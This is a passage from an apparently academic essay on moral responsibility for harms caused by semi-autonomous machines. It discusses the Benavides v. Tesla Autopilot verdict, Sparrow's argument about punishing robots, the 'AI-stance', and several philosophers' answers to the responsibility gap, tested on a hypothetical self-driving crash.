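An indirect measure showed the opposite pattern. People tend to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect, and many psychologists treat this as a sign that people feel they caused the effect. Participants underestimated the time slightly more with Bobby than alone. Le and colleagues suggest that the explicit ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while the time estimates reflect how strongly they connect an action with its result.

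Neither measure assesses blame, and feeling less in control is a poor excuse. A driver who relaxes because the car might brake can still brake, and Strasser's criteria depend on what the driver can actually do. If the effect carries over to cars, a partner that can step in may make people feel less in charge just when they need to pay attention, which would be a reason to extend the duty of vigilance into the interaction itself.

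### The Benavides verdict

Courts already divide fault for accidents involving driver assistance, and they give the machine no share. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend.

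In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, including about $42.6 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Reuters, 2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). According to the same article, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. If such a driver were found 67% at fault, the driver's side would collect nothing in most states.

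The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also filed a brief supporting Tesla (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, 2026). They argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

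The jury divided fault into percentages that add up to 100, but assigned none to Autopilot. It counted Autopilot's shortcomings against Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the company should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored them with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. So when a driver bears only part of the fault, the rest can go to the manufacturer rather than to the machine or to no one.

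Legal fault is not the same as moral responsibility, and this case was fairly easy in one respect. Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching the road without predicting exactly what Autopilot would do at that intersection. Strasser's argument is about harm that neither the user nor the producer could have foreseen. The case also reverses the roles in the driving lesson. The business groups stress that a driver using Autopilot had to monitor the car and be ready to intervene, which is the instructor's job, but McGee was looking for his phone.

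## Punishment, insurance and other answers to the responsibility gap

The Benavides jury could make Tesla pay damages, but it is harder to say what a jury could do to Autopilot. Strasser regards this as a serious problem for giving machines a share of responsibility. Holding a person responsible usually justifies some sanction. Machines can't suffer, so Strasser sees nothing that would count as punishing one, and it is then unclear what changes when people call a machine responsible. Strasser considers separating responsibility from consequences, but thinks this would call into question the point of assigning responsibility at all.

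### Punishing a machine

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley says the most fully developed version of this objection is about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He thinks that as such weapons become more autonomous, it will eventually be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict or control what the weapon would do, or the commanding officer, who did not choose its target. The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow thinks blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer.

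Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a guilty robot by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but they would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move others to sympathy, which mechanical friction would not do. If investigators later found that a different weapon had dropped the bomb for which the robot was punished, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk.

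One can question whether blame depends on punishment, since people blame dictators who died peacefully, though nobody can punish them now. But a dictator could have suffered punishment while alive, and a machine without feelings never could. Another reply is that punishment also corrects behaviour, and engineers can correct a machine by retraining it. But mechanics also correct faulty brakes, and nobody calls that punishment. If engineers only retrain the machine, calling it responsible adds nothing to calling it faulty.

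A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), similarly requires a responsible being to be able to feel the effect of other people's moral reactions, physically or mentally. Present machines can't do this, but the chapter uses a thought experiment to leave open whether future machines could. A scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that do the same work. If the person could still feel pain at the end, it would be hard to insist that no machine ever could. This is little help to Strasser, who wants an account that doesn't require machines to have feelings.

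Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the officer does not fully control what happens, but the child doesn't understand enough for punishment to be appropriate. Sparrow thinks there is a range of such agents, which are too autonomous for their commanders to be responsible for what they do but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Strasser's minimal moral agents seem to belong in this range. Strasser would give them a share of the responsibility, whereas Sparrow thinks that nobody can properly bear it. Ordinary practice is closer to Strasser's view, since a ten-year-old who breaks a window on purpose gets some blame, though less than an adult would. But we scold the child partly because the child can feel ashamed.

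### After the interaction

Strasser also leaves open what a machine is when it isn't interacting with anyone. On their account, it seems to be a social agent only during the interaction and to become a tool again afterwards, at the latest when someone switches it off. But we expect social agents to keep their status between encounters, as people do, and to understand how one encounter fits into a wider context.

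This matters because people usually assign blame afterwards. By the time investigators examine a crashed car, the partner that supposedly shared the blame is a tool again. A sleeping surgeon is still responsible for yesterday's operation, but the surgeon will wake up, remember it and perhaps regret it. A car may keep a record of the crash, but it is less clear that it can understand the crash as something it did. The manufacturer might also replace the car's software the following week, and then it would be hard to say whether the thing that made the mistake still existed.

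### Liability insurance

As a temporary solution, Strasser suggests that artificial partners could carry liability insurance, which would at least cover the damage financially. This would help victims, since someone injured by a car may need money for treatment long before anyone settles who was at fault, if anybody was.

But the car's owner or manufacturer pays the premiums, and an insurer pays the claim. Under some proposals to give robots a legal status of their own, the people behind the robot would likewise pay. One of these proposals describes the robot's legal personhood as merely a bundle of the legal responsibilities of its users, sellers and producers.

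Insurance does not require anyone to be responsible for the damage, as when homeowners insure against hail. Insuring a machine would work equally well if the machine were only a tool, so it does not support the idea that the machine is anything more. Insurance might still make accidents rarer, because higher premiums for accident-prone cars would give manufacturers a reason to build safer ones, but the sanction would then fall on the manufacturer rather than the machine.

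It would be different if the machine had its own money and cared about losing it. Sparrow imagines docking the wages of a robot that has projects it would like to spend them on. Strasser and Wilby, however, think that machines do not choose their own goals.

### The AI-stance

Strasser and Wilby start from Daniel Dennett's idea of a "stance", a way of explaining and predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the design stance towards an alarm clock expects it to ring at seven because that is how it is meant to work. Taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer means attributing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act rationally on them. The physical stance treats a thing only as a physical object.

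Strasser and Wilby think the design stance underestimates an artificial partner, because the partner behaves rationally within its own domain. They think the intentional stance overestimates it, because predictions based on that stance fail outside the domain. Some philosophers also hold that anything that can act intentionally is a full moral agent. The "AI-stance" is meant to lie between the two. It treats the machine as fully rational in choosing means but unable to compare, evaluate or reconsider ends. For example, a car might drive to the hospital well enough that its passenger can leave the driving to it, but it can't judge whether the trip is worth making.

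Strasser and Wilby suggest that people could then assign the machine moral responsibility within a limited domain, and that this might avoid the problems about sanctions and about its status between interactions. It does help with the machine's status, because a stance is something a person adopts. When the journey ends, the driver stops treating the car as a partner, which requires no mysterious change in the car. But this makes the car's responsibility depend on how people choose to explain it, and a person who is to blame for something is still to blame after others stop thinking of them as a partner.

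Limiting the domain helps much less with the problem of punishment, since the machine can't suffer inside the domain either. And the division between means and ends makes it harder to see how the machine could be morally responsible at all. Suppose a taxi driver whose passenger is in a hurry drives along the pavement. The driver is to blame for choosing that means, but only because they could have compared the ends and seen that the pedestrians' safety mattered more than the passenger's appointment. If a machine that can't compare ends chooses a terrible means, its choice looks more like a malfunction than a wrong. Its designers could tell it how much weight to give to pedestrians' safety, but then the designers would have made the comparison.

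Strasser and Wilby believe that evaluating ends would require artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle roughly the same range of problems as a person. They consider this unlikely in the near future, if it ever happens, partly because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a situation. Their forecast has held up poorly. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could write large programs, do original mathematics and work through a medical case, so the idea that each system is limited to one domain no longer holds. Such models will also discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing and sometimes refuse a request on moral grounds, so Strasser and Wilby's description of machines as "completely silent" about ends is not true of them.

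Refusing harmful requests doesn't show that the models choose their own ends. Strasser and Wilby cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that a machine's objective comes from outside, and training a model to refuse such requests is one way of giving it an objective. But people get many of their values from their upbringing, and we still consider them able to reflect on those values. If machines can now evaluate ends to some degree, the AI-stance underestimates them and the case for their moral agency is somewhat stronger than it was. Sparrow's objection would still apply, because being able to evaluate a goal doesn't make a machine able to suffer.

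### Beyond human control

Strasser does not count out-of-the-loop systems as partners, however capable they are, so sharing responsibility can't fill the gap where humans have the least control. Sparrow gives reasons to expect more such systems, at least in war. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and weapons that wait for human approval will be at a disadvantage against those that don't. If he is right, Strasser's proposal will leave out many of the machines for which people most need an answer to the responsibility gap.

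It also leaves out some cases in which a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but has little time to question the marks. The computer is a tool by Strasser's test because it only advises. If it marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot may have a good excuse, but the computer cannot bear the rest of the blame.

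### One accident and several verdicts

Other philosophers have proposed ways of closing the gap, or have denied that it exists. Their answers are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a driver is supervising a car that steers itself and keeps learning in use. The driver has studied the manual and is watching the road. A cyclist ahead is carrying a large mirror. The car classifies the reflection as an empty lane and steers into the cyclist, and the driver grabs the wheel half a second too late. The manufacturer had tested the car with thousands of cyclists, but never with one carrying a mirror.

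If the car is a minimal moral agent, Strasser's criteria favour giving it the larger share of responsibility, because it could react faster than the driver and the driver could not have predicted what it would do.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends a simpler view, that only people can be responsible, because people design, own and operate robots and determine their goals. An investigator would then ask only whether the driver or the manufacturer had been careless. If neither had, nobody would be to blame for the crash. The best argument for this view is that a company has less reason to make its product safe if it can blame the product for accidents.

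Some philosophers agree with Strasser that humans and machines act together, but still hold only the humans responsible. In one of their examples, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising it, so the adult is responsible. A self-driving car is like the child. It pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals and can stop or reprogram it, and it can't defend its conduct against criticism. Whoever was supervising the car would therefore be responsible for the mirror crash. That could be the driver, or the company if its engineers monitor the car and update its software.

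Strasser also compares humans and machines with adults and children, but puts the machine in the adult's place because of its skill. In the bank robbery, authority matters instead. Authority explains well why someone who sends a machine to do a job can't disown the result. It is a less convincing basis for responsibility in the half second when the driver had authority over the car but no time to use it. Bringing in more people may not help. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) point out in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that if no individual has the necessary knowledge and control, no group of people has them either.

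Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, drops the requirement that anyone be at fault. He addresses harms that result from a combination of many morally neutral actions. He proposes identifying the harm, finding the network of agents that caused it, and treating each agent as fully responsible by default, unless it can show that it was not involved. The agents then adjust their behaviour, and the procedure repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Machines can be among these agents if they meet roughly the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set for agency.

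Floridi takes two examples from Dutch Supreme Court rulings. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, and in 1948 the court ruled that if a third joins them, each of the three is entirely responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. In a 1931 case, three boats were allowed to moor in a row. When a fourth tied up beside them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could do much less about it.

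In the mirror case, the driver, the manufacturer and the car would each be fully responsible by default, so no one would need to calculate shares. This scheme is attractive because people who know in advance that they will all be held responsible for a crash have a reason to make one another careful. Floridi admits that it can be unfair to someone who could have done nothing to prevent the crash, and that it may make some people too cautious. The scheme also avoids Sparrow's objection, but only because it requires so little of the car, which is responsible in Floridi's sense if it is due for correction.

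Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, suggests that a person can take on responsibility by a speech act, much as people give permission by consenting. Champagne and Tonkens had argued that a military commander can and must agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this and proposes that people make themselves *answerable* for the harm, which they can do even after it has happened. The head of the car company could visit the injured cyclist and promise to answer for the crash, even if nobody at the company was at fault. The cyclist would then have someone to question, which an insurance payment doesn't provide. However, this requires somebody to volunteer. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, also notes that having someone who is answerable does not guarantee that anyone is accountable, so the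 cyclist might get a full explanation and still have nobody to blame.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that the car has an excuse. If someone secretly manipulates a person into wanting something, the person is not responsible for acting on that desire. Courtenage thinks machines are in a similar position, because their designers have determined the beliefs and desires they act on. This is a serious challenge to Strasser, since it would excuse even a machine that makes real choices. The argument starts from much the same premise as the AI-stance, that machines get their ends from somebody else, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Courtenage thinks the manufacturer can still be responsible because, although companies are artificial too, their decisions draw on the free choices of their human members.

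Courtenage allows an exception for "weak design", which might be abstract enough to leave a machine the freedom that responsibility requires. The car in the example may come closer to this than most machines, since it learned some of its behaviour on the road and its designers did not determine all its beliefs about reflections. But it isn't obvious that learning made the car any freer, because it didn't choose what it learned from traffic.

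The 2025 handbook chapter argues that a lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist cannot control the car during the seizure, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. The user of a self-driving car likewise knows what kinds of accident can happen, but not when or where. On this view, the driver in the mirror case is responsible, because hitting a cyclist is a foreseeable kind of accident even if the mirror was not.

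This argument seems to prove too much. By the same reasoning, a driver whose well-kept brakes failed would be to blame, since everyone knows that brakes sometimes fail. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because the risk was unreasonably high, not merely because it was foreseeable. If the self-driving car is safer than an ordinary one, using it might even be the more responsible choice.

The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but argues that a gap need not be a moral disaster. Engineers can often prevent a repetition without blaming anyone, and if a victim dies, a funeral can affirm the value of the person's life. The point about prevention is good, but a funeral is a poorer substitute for blame, because people also hold funerals for those who die of old age, and a family doesn't learn from the ceremony whether anyone wronged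 them.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others: an "epistemic responsibility gap", where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a "control misalignment", where the wrong people or systems have control. For the mirror crash, this would mean looking for negligence hidden by the system's complexity, and asking separately whether a car should be able to swerve faster than its driver can stop it. Engineers could act on the answer to the second question even if nobody was to blame.

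Whether any gap then remains depends on the kind of event the crash was. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and the amount we have strong intuitions that someone should bear. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible. If the mirror crash was like the storm, no responsibility is left over to assign to Strasser's machine. If it was different, that is probably because people built the car, sold it and let it steer, which gives us reason to reconsider their responsibility.
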